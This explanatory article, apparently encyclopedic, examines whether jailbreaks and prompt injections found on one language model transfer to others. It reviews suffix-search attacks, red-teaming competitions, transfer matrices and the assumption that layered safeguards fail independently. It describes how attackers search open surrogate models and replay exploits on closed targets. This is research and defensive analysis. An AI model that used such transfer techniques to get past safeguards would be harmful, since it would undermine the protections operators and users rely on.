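# Transfer of a single exploit and shared susceptibility to an attack method

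## Attacks on AI models and the claim that different models fail independently

Transfer and shared susceptibility are two ways AI models can have a security weakness in common. An exploit is an input, a text or an image, that makes a model do something its developer trained or instructed it not to do. The exploit transfers if the same input, unchanged, also works on another model. An attack method is a procedure that searches for an exploit against a given model. Models share a susceptibility when the same attack method, rerun on each within a stated budget of queries, computation or expert time, succeeds on all of them.

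The difference matters because engineers often combine AI models, or put several safeguards around one model, hoping that an attack that gets past one will not get past the next. This hope predates language models. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) cites a 2003 warning by Geer and colleagues that a network of computers running identical software can fall to a single exploit, and compares the problem to a population without the genetic diversity to survive a virus. Variety is the obvious remedy, but how much it helps depends on what an attacker who has broken one model must do to break the next.

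### How a language model comes to refuse

A language model first learns to continue text from a very large body of writing. This gives it broad knowledge, some of it dangerous, but does not make it reliably follow or refuse instructions. Developers train it to do so afterwards, and the standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and further training adjusts its weights (the numerical parameters that determine its output) to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. If raters consistently prefer a refusal over instructions for building a weapon, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests.

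Human ratings contain mistakes and biases, and a model in use can meet situations that its training never covered. Developers therefore add adversarial training, in which they construct attacks on their own model and train it to handle them properly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that this requires specific examples of failure, so developers have to keep patching new failures as attackers find them. Operators also add filters outside the model to screen its inputs and outputs.

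Refusal is thus a tendency that a model learns in training, and researchers can measure it in the model's internal activity. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) builds on work by Arditi and colleagues, who identified a "refusal direction". To find it, researchers average the model's internal activity over harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activity makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting the vector makes it less likely to refuse harmful ones. The tendency to refuse can be strong on most inputs and weak on a few, and attackers search for those few.

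### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and judges

Here, a request is one harmful task that the attacker wants carried out, often called a behavior in benchmarks. A jailbreak is an exploit that a user applies to make a model comply with a request it would ordinarily refuse. A prompt injection is text containing instructions that compete with those of the system's operator or user. The attacker may type it directly into the conversation. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in material that the model will read while working for someone else, so the user is the victim. Some authors use "prompt injection" more broadly, for any input designed to get around a model's safeguards.

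Indirect injection works because current models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from untrusted text. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) treats this weakness as an architectural problem that a better-worded system prompt will not fix. The danger is greatest for agents, AI systems that use tools and act with little supervision, because they routinely read web pages, emails and database records. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber-security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, gives an example in which an attacker puts instructions in a phishing email and an agent that monitors the mailbox downloads malware.

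Researchers summarise such attacks by an attack success rate, which depends heavily on what they count. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public competition in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. Of about 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 succeeded, or roughly 3.4 percent. The average rate per user session was 12.7 percent, with 27.1 percent for indirect injections and 5.7 percent for direct ones. Counted by target behavior, the rate was 100 percent, because participants repeatedly succeeded against every model on every behavior.

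A person, a program or another model also has to judge whether an attack has succeeded. In the competition, AI systems gave the first verdict and human experts heard appeals. Ball and colleagues used a language model as judge and compared its verdicts with those of people, who agreed with it 98.65 percent of the time. Such high agreement shows that the judge applies its criterion well, but doesn't show whether the criterion was a good choice. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a competition with two judges. One checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and the other checked whether its visible reply met further conditions, such as hiding the injection from the user. Models that rarely carried out the action still differed widely on the combined test. Comparisons between models need the same judge throughout, but even then the judge's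 errors can mislead. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) lists a shared judge among the things that could make two safeguards appear to fail together.

### What the attacker can see

Most automated attack methods propose an input, score how close it came to success, revise it, and repeat until a judge declares success or the budget runs out. Strong attackers differ from weaker ones largely in the quality of their scoring.

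An attacker who can read a model's weights can run the model privately, as often as the hardware allows. The attacker can compute how likely the model is to comply with any input and which small changes to the input would make compliance more likely. Anyone has this access to an open-weight model, one whose developer has made the weights available for download. An attacker who can only send queries sees only the replies, and a flat refusal gives little indication of whether the last revision helped. The operator can also limit the number of queries or close the account. *SAGE* (2026), a proposal for layered controls on generative AI, includes such an attacker in its threat model, an outsider with a capped query rate who can vary prompts and sessions but cannot alter the deployed code. It does not cover theft of the weights.

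An attacker who can only query a model can still do harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed figures that AI developers had published for prompt injection and found that success rates were slowly falling, but an attacker with ten tries still got through about half the time. A model's failure rate means little unless we know how many attempts the attacker had.

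The attacker can get around the restriction by searching for an exploit on a surrogate model, which is open to inspection, and then using it on the target model, the one under attack. The surrogate is then the source model, the one on which the exploit was first found. This approach works only if the exploit transfers. The transfer rate is the share of exploits successful on the source model that also work, unchanged, on another model.

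### The multiplication argument

Suppose that an operator runs two models from different developers, that each fails against one attack in ten, and that harm follows only if both fail. The probability of harm is the probability that the first fails, multiplied by the probability that the second fails given that the first has. If the failures are independent, one model's failure leaves the probability of the other's unchanged, so the second factor is still 0.1 and the result is

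0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

The operator has cut the risk tenfold without improving either model. The same calculation applies to two safeguards around one model, such as a filter and the model's own training to refuse. Dung and Mai (2025) extend it to ten safety techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If each technique fails with probability 0.1 and the failures are independent, all ten fail together with probability 0.0000000001. A single technique ten times as reliable as any of them would fail with probability 0.01. Nobody knows how to build one safeguard that fails only once in ten billion cases, but mediocre safeguards are plentiful, and the arithmetic seems to show that combining enough of them would achieve that rate.

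Dung and Mai then consider the opposite case, in which all ten techniques fail in exactly the same situations. The probability that all ten fail stays at 0.1, so nine of them add nothing. Real systems will usually lie somewhere between these two extremes, and where they lie can change that probability by several orders of magnitude.

The calculation also applies only if the attacker has to beat every model. If two models guard the same secret in different places, the attacker needs to beat only one of them, and independence works against the defender. The chance that at least one model fails is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.19, nearly double the 0.1 chance for a single model.

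Recent technical advice makes this argument both with and without explicit arithmetic. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if each layer misses an attack with some probability and the layers fail independently, the attack's probability of success is the product of those probabilities. The book complains that everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth", and it proposes correcting the product where independence fails. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) gives no calculation but expects a combination of defences to be effective because their mistakes are likely to be uncorrelated.

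*A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) contains the fullest recommendation to mix models, as opposed to mixing safeguards. It borrows a method from distributed computing in which several machines vote and the system keeps working even if some of them misbehave. Tolerating *f* faulty members takes at least 3*f* + 1 members in total, so a group of four models can tolerate one faulty model. deVadoss and Artzt want the models to differ in algorithm, architecture, hardware and training data, and ideally to come from different vendors, so that they "won't all make the same mistakes". They don't multiply probabilities, but their guarantee also depends on the models failing independently, because a vote among four models can't tolerate an input that defeats two of them at once.

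In official guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend overlapping layers of control to avoid a single point of failure. For high-stakes actions, they recommend requiring both agreement among several agents and human approval. They do not claim that the layers are independent or quantify the benefit.

Other authors recommend using a variety of models but doubt that choosing different vendors is enough to make their failures independent. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warned in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that a single adversarial prompt can trigger every agent built on the same base model, and that the agents' agreement then looks like confirmation. Its later explainer, *Scaling Sameness*, advises varying the underlying models but cautions that changing provider is not enough. *Builder,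 Defender, Breaker* (2026) presents mixing vendors' models as the most direct technical answer to correlated failure. It also calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public text, derive models from common bases and test against common suites. It cites evidence that diversity partly works. In one experiment, majority voting among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models improved reliability by less than half as much as independence would predict.

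Those experiments concern ordinary programming errors, which nobody was trying to cause. An attack is a harder test because the attacker can choose an input with both models in mind. Alotaibi and Ahmed draw this point from the older literature on redundant systems, where two components facing the same adversary have a common cause of failure, however different their designs. They also found that no study in the security literature on language models had measured whether any two safeguards fail on different inputs, although that literature routinely recommends stacking them. *SAGE* similarly calls independence "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact".

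### Two models and one attacker

Even a careful measurement can mislead. Suppose two developers have each trained a chatbot, A and B, to refuse a certain request. An attacker runs an attack method on A, and after hundreds of rounds of proposing, scoring and revising inputs, the method finds one, *x*, that gets A to comply. The attacker then sends *x* to B, and B refuses.

An observer who stopped testing there would record that the exploit did not transfer, and might recommend running the two models side by side. Now suppose the attacker runs the same method from scratch on B, with the same budget, and finds a different input, *y*, that works on B but that A refuses.

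Neither *x* nor *y* breaks both models, and on this evidence A and B look diverse. But the same method breaks each of them separately, so a company that replaced A with B after the first attack would have gained only the time that the second search took. The story doesn't show whether somebody could build a single input that breaks both. The method shaped *x* for A alone, so the failure of *x* on B doesn't rule out such an input. A joint attack, which scores every candidate against both models at the same time, might find one or might exhaust its budget first.

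These answers affect different parts of the multiplication argument. If A and B both read one incoming email and must both approve a payment, the attacker needs *z*, and the argument depends on the models failing independently on the same input. If A protects one bank and B another, the attacker can use *x* on the first and *y* on the second, even if neither works on both. If a fresh search breaks each model nearly every time, both failure rates are close to 1, and so is their product, whether or not the failures are independent. The figure of 0.1 depends on the attack method and budget as well as the model.

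Alotaibi and Ahmed draw nearly the same distinctions for safeguards around a single model. They ask separately whether an attacker who searches afresh against each safeguard can elicit the same behaviors, whether two safeguards fail on an identical prompt, and what an attacker achieves against the whole pipeline. They argue that none of these measurements can substitute for another. A prompt shaped to pass a filter that flags unnatural text will be fluent, but fluency does not help it pass a classifier that judges meaning, so both safeguards can be easy to beat separately and hard to beat with one prompt. They report that an earlier version of their own work confused the first two questions by measuring the results of separate searches while describing safeguards that "fail on the same inputs".

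*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* considers the related question of how many distinct attacks it takes to compromise a pool of models. For A and B, the answer is two if the attacker has only *x* and *y*, and one if *z* exists.

### Transfer between image classifiers, 2013 to 2017

Researchers first encountered the question of whether the same input can fool different models in work on image classifiers, which assign labels to photographs. Work by Szegedy and colleagues, circulated in 2013 and published in 2014, drew attention to adversarial examples, images with small, carefully chosen changes that cause a classifier to mislabel them. Ball and colleagues, who review this history, credit that work and a 2016 study by Papernot and colleagues with the observation that changes computed for one model often work on others. The finding was puzzling because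 the procedure hadn't taken the other models into account.

By 2017, researchers were trying to explain why attacks transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues studied linear and quadratic models, which are simple enough to analyse mathematically, and identified conditions on the data distribution under which transfer occurs. Their result suggests that two models can acquire the same weakness from their training data, in which case designing them differently offers limited protection.

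Transfer became a central topic again when researchers began to jailbreak language models. Much of the later work, including that of Ball and colleagues, studies short nonsensical strings that a search program computes and an attacker appends to a request. These strings sometimes work on requests and models they were not optimised for. Transfer is uneven, however. Ball and colleagues found that strings computed on a model with stronger safety training transferred to a weaker one better than the other way around.

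## How often an exploit found on one model works on another

Transfer varies between pairs of models, and within a pair it can be common in one direction and rare in the other. Researchers therefore record it in a transfer matrix, a table with a row for each source model and a column for each target model. They collect exploits that worked on each source, send them unchanged to every target, and have a judge mark the replies. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) defines the entry for source *i* and target *j* as the proportion of jailbreaks successful on *i* that also succeed on *j*. A row shows how widely one model's exploits work on other models, and a column shows how easily other models' exploits work on one target.

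### Why the diagonal matters

The diagonal entries give the success rate when researchers rerun exploits on the model they came from. This rate is often much lower than 100 percent, even though every exploit has already worked on that model, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random and may refuse an input that it complied with earlier.

Collecting only successful exploits widens the gap. Suppose attackers send 1,000 inputs to model A, and each has a 5 percent chance of working on any given try. About 50 will succeed, but when researchers rerun those 50 on A, only two or three will work again. If two or three also work on model B, the exploits work as well on B as on A. But a reader who assumed that they always work on A would see a transfer rate of about 5 percent and conclude that they hardly transfer.

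A transfer rate should therefore be compared with the diagonal entry in the same row. If 30 percent of a model's exploits work on a target, they are half as effective there as on the source model when the diagonal entry is 60 percent, and equally effective when it is 30 percent. *SoK* (2026), a survey of how well language models withstand jailbreaks, divides the success rate on the target by the success rate on the source. For several attack methods the average ratio was above 1, meaning the exploits worked better on models they were not made for. The survey suggests that this happens when the source is more capable or more safety-conscious than the target.

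### The 2023 claim that jailbreaks transfer

The belief that jailbreaks transfer widely between language models goes back to *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023). Their search program computes a suffix, the kind of appended string that Ball and colleagues later studied, and scores each candidate by how likely the source models are to comply. They ran it twice on two sizes of Vicuna, an open-weight model, with 25 harmful requests. They computed another suffix on Vicuna and two sizes of a second open-weight model, Guanaco. They then tested the suffixes on 388 new requests and on commercial models whose weights they could not read. The table gives the percentage of those requests on which each attack worked.

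| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of two suffixes from Vicuna | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Any of four suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The bottom row, which has the most striking figures, counts a request as a success if at least one of four suffixes worked, so it describes an attacker with four tries. The middle rows are closer to the transfer rate of a single fixed suffix. For GPT-3.5, this is the difference between 47 and 87 percent. The standard for PaLM 2 is looser still, because the researchers sampled eight replies to each input and counted a success if any of them complied.

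These rows have no diagonal entries, but another experiment in the paper gives a rough substitute. A suffix computed on the smaller Vicuna alone worked on 98 of 100 new requests to that model. Transfer from Vicuna to GPT-4, at about 35 percent, was roughly a third as effective. That is a large effect for an input computed without any access to GPT-4, but most attempts on GPT-4 still failed, as did nearly all attempts on Claude 2.

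The rate also depends on when the researcher stops the search. Zou and colleagues found that transfer to commercial models rose during the first half of a run and then began to fall. They took this as a sign that the suffix was becoming too closely fitted to its source models (overfitting). *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* draws a similar conclusion about a different search procedure, whose jailbreaks seemed to become more tailored to the source and less effective on smaller models.

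### A test on thirteen open models

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, tested the 2023 claim on 13 open-weight models. Developers had trained six of them (two sizes of Llama 2, two sizes of Gemma and two versions of Starling) for safety by preference optimisation. This kind of training uses comparisons between better and worse answers, and includes reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimisation. The other seven models, including Vicuna and Guanaco, had no safety training of this kind.

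The researchers took three sets of source models from the 2023 paper and computed three suffixes on each set. They measured the attack success rate with the suffix minus the rate without it, and counted any decrease as zero. They subtracted the rate without the suffix because some models comply with many harmful requests even when nobody attacks them.

Transfer was inconsistent among the seven models without preference optimisation. For example, suffixes from Vicuna worked to some extent on Guanaco and Koala but sometimes failed on other models in the group. On the six preference-optimised models, the average change was close to zero for every source set. Two other attack methods gave similarly inconsistent results.

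The researchers then tested whether suffixes computed on the preference-optimised models themselves, which are harder to attack, would transfer better, and they did not. Suffixes computed on either the smaller or the larger Llama 2 failed on the other, although the two models differ mainly in size. But many of these suffixes also failed on the model they were computed on. On the larger Llama 2, three suffixes raised the success rate by an average of only 4 percentage points, and two of the three elicited no harmful replies. The third must therefore account for the whole average, with a gain of about 12 points, or three of the 25 requests.

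The zeros for transfer between the two sizes of Llama 2 are therefore weak evidence about whether the two models share weaknesses, because an exploit that doesn't work on its source has nothing to transfer. They mainly show that the search was failing, even though Meade and colleagues let it run for up to 24 hours and, on average, for more than three times as many rounds as the 2023 study. The zeros for suffixes from Vicuna are more informative, because those suffixes did work on Vicuna.

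Zou and colleagues had reported that a suffix computed on the smaller Llama 2 worked on 84 percent of new requests to that model. The later results differed, which suggests that the outcome of one run does not reliably predict the next. Meade and colleagues therefore ask researchers to report how many runs they made and to test on a wide range of models.

Their study differed from the original in several ways, including its more varied requests and its judge. It used Llama Guard, a model that classifies replies as harmful or harmless, while the original checked replies for certain strings of text. To find out which difference mattered, the researchers repeated part of the 2023 experiment with the requests, search length and judge used in 2023. They got similar results on the four models that both studies covered, but the suffixes failed on the smaller Llama 2, which they added as a target.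 The disagreement therefore came mainly from the choice of target models. The 2023 study had tested its suffixes on many models that were easy to break and had published no transfer results for Llama 2.

The later study does not prove that transferable suffixes are rare in every setting. It reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, which had undergone preference optimisation, but found little transfer to GPT-4. It discusses commercial models only briefly because their developers may have patched them or added filters without saying so. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that a suffix computed on one model for one request can work on other requests and models. Both findings can be true if such suffixes exist but most runs of the search fail to find them, and Meade and colleagues state that they do not deny that such suffixes exist.

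### The 2025 competition

Unlike computed suffixes, the attacks collected in the two public competitions described earlier were written by people. They targeted agents with tools, and the organisers of both competitions reran some of the successful ones on other models.

After the 2025 competition, the organisers filtered the successful attacks with a stricter AI judge and sampled up to five for each combination of model and target behavior, which gave a benchmark of 4,700 attacks. For the transfer matrix, they tried attacks designed for one model on each of the others, with as little randomness in the replies as the providers allowed. When an attack took several turns, they replayed the conversation up to the last turn, including the source model's earlier replies, and the target wrote only the final reply. The conversation might have gone differently if the target had written every reply.

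The entries on the diagonal were the highest. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes three patterns in the rest of the matrix. Attacks that had beaten robust models tended to work on many other models. Models from the same family or developer, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses. The least robust models were vulnerable to attacks found on almost any other model. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou said that between 15 and 50 percent of attacks remain effective on a different model.

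The organisers inferred that the models shared underlying vulnerabilities, and that this created a risk of "correlated failures across different AI systems". The matrix shows that an attack that has beaten one model often beats another. But if B fails on 40 percent of the attacks that beat A, the failures are correlated only if B fails less often on attacks in general. We can't calculate that general failure rate from the matrix, because it contains no attack that failed on every model. The pattern within families is better evidence of shared weaknesses, because the targets being compared received the same attacks.

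### The 2026 competition

The 2026 competition on indirect prompt injection produced a more detailed matrix. The organisers sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They reran these on the 13 models in the competition and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that answers without extended reasoning. Four of the 15 models could not process images and received only the 2,449 attacks that did not require any.

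The share of attacks in the set that worked varied greatly between targets. It was 53 percent on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, 45 percent on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust, at 2.5 percent. These rates include attacks originally found on the target itself, which affects the Opus figure most. About 67 attacks worked on Opus, and at least 22 of these were originally found on it, because at least half of the 44 exploits found on Opus worked again when the organisers reran them. The rate on Opus for exploits found on other models was therefore at most about 1.7 percent.

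Transfer rates differed just as much by the model an attack was found on. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus worked on the other models 44 to 81 percent of the time. Attacks found on Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked 12 to 69 percent of the time, and they were the only ones from another model to exceed 10 percent on Opus. Attacks found on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 worked more than 10 percent of the time on every other target but only 1 to 5 percent of the time on Opus. Of the 276 attacks found on Qwen3 VL, none worked on Opus and 1 percent worked on Sonnet, although 25 to 64 percent worked on more vulnerable models. The organisers also identified and published 95 successful attacks on Qwen that did not transfer to any closed model.

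*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that exploits rerun on the Claude or GPT model they were found on worked at least 50 percent of the time, about the same as for weaker models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 VL. If the rate for Opus was near 50 percent, its exploits worked on many other models about as often as on Opus itself, and on some of them more often. But the Opus results cover only 44 exploits, so a rate of 44 percent means 19 successes, and chance alone could easily move it by ten points.

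### Robust sources, weak targets

In both competitions, exploits from robust models worked widely on weak ones, but the reverse was rare. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary of the 2026 results by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports the same pattern. Ball and colleagues had found this pattern for computed suffixes.

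*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found the same pattern among four open-weight models. The table shows the percentage of exploits found on each source model that drew a seriously harmful reply (at least 4 on a scale from 0 to 5) from each target model. It lists the models from least to most robust, judged by their average resistance to five kinds of attack. The study did not report results for exploits tested on their own source model.

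| Source | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss 20B | gpt-oss 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | – | 64 | 16 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92 | – | 8 | 6 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 82 | 70 | – | 24 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 70 | 46 | 72 | – |

In the top three rows, success falls steadily as the target becomes more robust. But in the bottom row, exploits from the larger gpt-oss model worked better on the smaller one than on Llama, even though Llama was the weaker target overall. A shared developer and training process could explain this, and it fits the resemblance between models of the same family in the 2025 matrix. In the first column, the most robust source had the lowest transfer rate to the weakest target. Exploits from a robust source seem to have a better chance against other robust targets, but not against every target.

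The asymmetry may look like evidence that robust and weak models fail for different reasons, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* suggests as much. But part of it is simple arithmetic. Imagine 1,000 inputs, each tried on a robust model A and a weak model B. Five defeat A, 100 defeat B, and four defeat both. The transfer rate from A to B is 4/5, or 80 percent. From B to A it is 4/100, or 4 percent. The same four inputs produce both figures. Whenever researchers try one pool of inputs on both models,

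P(B fails | A fails) / P(A fails | B fails) = P(B fails) / P(A fails).

The two transfer rates must differ by the same factor as the models' overall failure rates. The overlap in this example is more informative than the asymmetry. B fails on 80 percent of the inputs that beat A, but if the models failed independently, it would fail on only 10 percent of them, its rate for the whole pool. The formula applies only loosely to the competitions, which had no common pool of inputs because participants shaped their attacks for particular models.

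Another possible cause is that the scenarios differ in difficulty. In the main rounds of the 2026 competition, participants broke Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The exploits in the Opus row therefore come from scenarios where even Opus could fail, and these may be easier to attack on any model. Comparing transfer rates within the same scenarios would show how much of the high rate comes from the exploits themselves.

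The asymmetry matters to anyone who combines models, because the added protection depends on which model an attacker starts with. Suppose an operator requires both Opus 4.5 and Qwen3 VL to approve an action. An exploit first found on Qwen will almost certainly fail on Opus, but one first found on Opus has a good chance of working on Qwen too. Qwen therefore adds limited protection against an attacker who starts with Opus, the harder model to exploit.

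### What can distort a transfer matrix

Both competition matrices include only attacks that had already succeeded, so their success rates are higher than those for ordinary attempts. During the 2026 competition, 0.5 percent of attempts against Opus succeeded, compared with 2.5 percent of the selected attacks. More attacks succeed against weak models, so more of the selected attacks come from them. Six of the 13 source models, led by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 344 attacks, supplied 63 percent of the total, while Opus supplied less than 2 percent. An average over all the attacks therefore mostly reflects exploits found on weak models, which transfer poorly to robust ones.

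The label "source model" is also less certain in a competition than in a laboratory. The program in the 2023 study computed its suffixes on known models, but a competition participant can discover an idea on one model, adapt it to a second, and submit it as a success against the second. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* acknowledges that this may inflate the apparent transfer. The organisers removed exact duplicates only within each combination of model and scenario, so the same text could enter the set under two source models and then appear to transfer perfectly between them. The platform hid the models' names, but participants could still try one idea on several models. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity, so the exploits in a row may be variations on a few people's ideas.

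The organisers ran each attack only once on each model. Random errors largely cancel out over hundreds of attacks, but a single run is weak evidence about any one exploit. An attack that works half the time on a target has a 50% chance of being recorded as a failure to transfer. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their external filters, so the matrix covers only the models themselves. An exploit that transfers in it might not get past a deployed product.

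Errors by the judge can make an exploit appear to transfer when it doesn't. If an input draws the same useless reply from several models, and the judge mistakes that reply for compliance, the matrix will record one exploit that works on all of them. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) shows how large such errors can be. It tested eight attacks on three models, with 50 requests each, and scored the replies with different judges. For one attack that relied on translation, a judge based on refusal phrases counted 144 successes out of 150 (96 percent), a judge model trained for the purpose counted 94, and another judge counted only four. Many replies neither refused nor helped. Of the 50 final replies from Vicuna, 31 merely translated the request back into English.

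The competitions had stricter judges, but participants had a reason to look for the judges' weaknesses. When the organisers of the 2025 competition checked some submissions by hand, they found several that had satisfied the automated judge without meeting the real goal. In one, the agent repeated a single French word that resembles an English one, and the judge accepted this as a passage in a forbidden language. Because such tricks exploit the judge, they can work with any model that cooperates. The organisers used a single AI model to judge the replies when they reran the attacks, and a trick that had passed the competition's judges might pass that one too.

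### Results for newer models

Published results on more recent models tend to cover either one source model and many targets, or many attacks with one overall figure per target. *ContextualJailbreak* took 40 exploits found on the larger gpt-oss model and replayed them word for word on five commercial models. The rate of seriously harmful replies was 90 percent on GPT-4o mini, 70 percent on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, 17.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are high for exploits that were not adapted to the targets, but they depend on the scoring threshold. All 40 exploits had earned the top score of 5 on the source model, while the study counted a score of 4 or higher on a target as successful transfer. If replies from the targets must also score 5, the rates fall to 27.5 percent on GPT-4o mini, 17.5 percent on GPT-5, 22.5 percent on Gemini 3 Flash,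 7.5 percent on Opus and 5 percent on Sonnet. The judge was the same gpt-oss model on which the exploits were found, and the study did not check its scores against human ratings.

*JailBound* (November 2026) reports a similar divide between open-weight and closed models. Its exploits came from a single open-weight model, Qwen2.5 14B, and many worked on open-weight models from other families. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the average success rate was 20.8 percent, with 16.1 percent on one set of requests and 25.5 percent on another. The paper lists several possible reasons for the lower rate on closed models, including filters outside the model. Researchers who can reach a model only through its provider's service cannot separate the effect of such filters from the model's own resistance. The Sonnet 4.5 rate is much higher than the zero percent for attacks from Qwen3 VL on Opus 4.5, but the two experiments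 used different attacks, tasks and judges, so the difference does not show that transfer has increased.

The latest models are considerably harder to attack with indirect prompt injection. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports July benchmark results in which a single attempt succeeded 0.2 percent of the time on Claude Opus 5, 0.5 percent on its predecessor Opus 4.8 and 3.1 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol. Success rates were higher when the attacker had more tries. Anthropic describes its later Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of this kind. These results give one rate per target model and do not break it down by the model on which the attack was found, so they cannot show whether the few attacks that worked on Opus 5 also worked on GPT-5.6 Sol.

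## Why some exploits carry over and others do not

Exploits found on robust models often work on weaker ones, while the reverse is rare. Differences in robustness partly explain this gap, but not why an input shaped for one model affects another at all. Researchers have looked for the cause in the training data, in how models represent their inputs, and in the search that produced the exploit.

### Fragile features in the training data

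The best-known explanation comes from work on image classifiers. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers trained on similar images learn the same fragile features. A feature here is any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. Suppose a classifier sorts images into two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. The feature is useful if the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero, meaning *f* tends to be higher for one class than for the other. It is robust if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the most damaging small change to every image.

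Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so classifiers also learn features that are useful but not robust, including patterns too faint for people to notice. An attacker who reverses such a feature can fool any classifier that relies on it.

To test this, the researchers slightly altered each image in a training set until an existing classifier assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the new images looked mislabelled. The researchers trained a new classifier on them and tested it on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, it was right 63.3 percent of the time, compared with 95.3 percent after normal training and 10 percent for guessing. In a harder version, they chose each wrong class by a fixed rule based on the original class, so a classifier that relied on the visible shapes would give wrong answers.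 Accuracy was still 43.7 percent. The alterations that fooled the first classifier must therefore contain information about the classes.

The researchers then trained five classifier designs on altered images made with one design, ResNet-50. ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images. Five designs are a small sample, but this pattern is expected if transfer comes from shared fragile features.

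Not every adversarial example fits the explanation. Nakkiran constructed alterations designed not to transfer, and a new classifier could not learn the classes from them. Ilyas and colleagues count this as support for the explanation, because alterations without shared features should not transfer, and a new classifier should learn nothing from them. They accept, however, that some weaknesses have other causes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes a different point, arguing that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones. Transfer would come from shared features on either view.

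### Language models trained on the same data

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) tested whether training data alone determines which exploits work by comparing small language models trained on identical data. For each of 25 text collections, they took three models from separate pretraining runs, which differed in their initial weights and the order of the data. They then made two versions of each model by applying the same safety training with the examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. They sent each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts to every model 20 times and recorded how often each prompt avoided a refusal.

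The table compares pairs of models. The second column gives the correlation between each prompt's success rates on the two models. The third covers only prompts that worked at least nine times in ten on one model, and gives the percentage that also did so on the other. The last shows how often the best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on the other.

| What the two models shared | Correlation | Reliable prompts in common (%) | Same best template (%) |
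|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0 | 67 |
| Data, but not the run | 0.811 | 60.9 | 27 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7 | – |

Most of the drop in correlation came from the new run, and changing the data as well made little further difference. Even repeated runs with the same initial weights and data order had a correlation of only 0.844, because tiny numerical differences in the computation produced a different model. The data had more influence on how often a model failed overall, accounting for about half of the variation in that rate between models.

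The models still shared many vulnerabilities. The tenth of prompts that most often broke one model broke a model from another run on the same data 93 percent as often. The best attack can therefore change from run to run while most of the vulnerability remains. The results also don't rule out shared features as an explanation. All 25 collections draw on large amounts of web text, so models trained on different collections may have learned many of the same patterns. The models also had the same architecture and safety training.

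The largest models had only a billion parameters, and the automated judge wrongly labelled many refusals as compliance. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 replies from four models by hand. By their labels, sharing a run raised the uncorrected correlation by 0.156, compared with 0.203 by the judge's labels.

### Internal representations and the refusal direction

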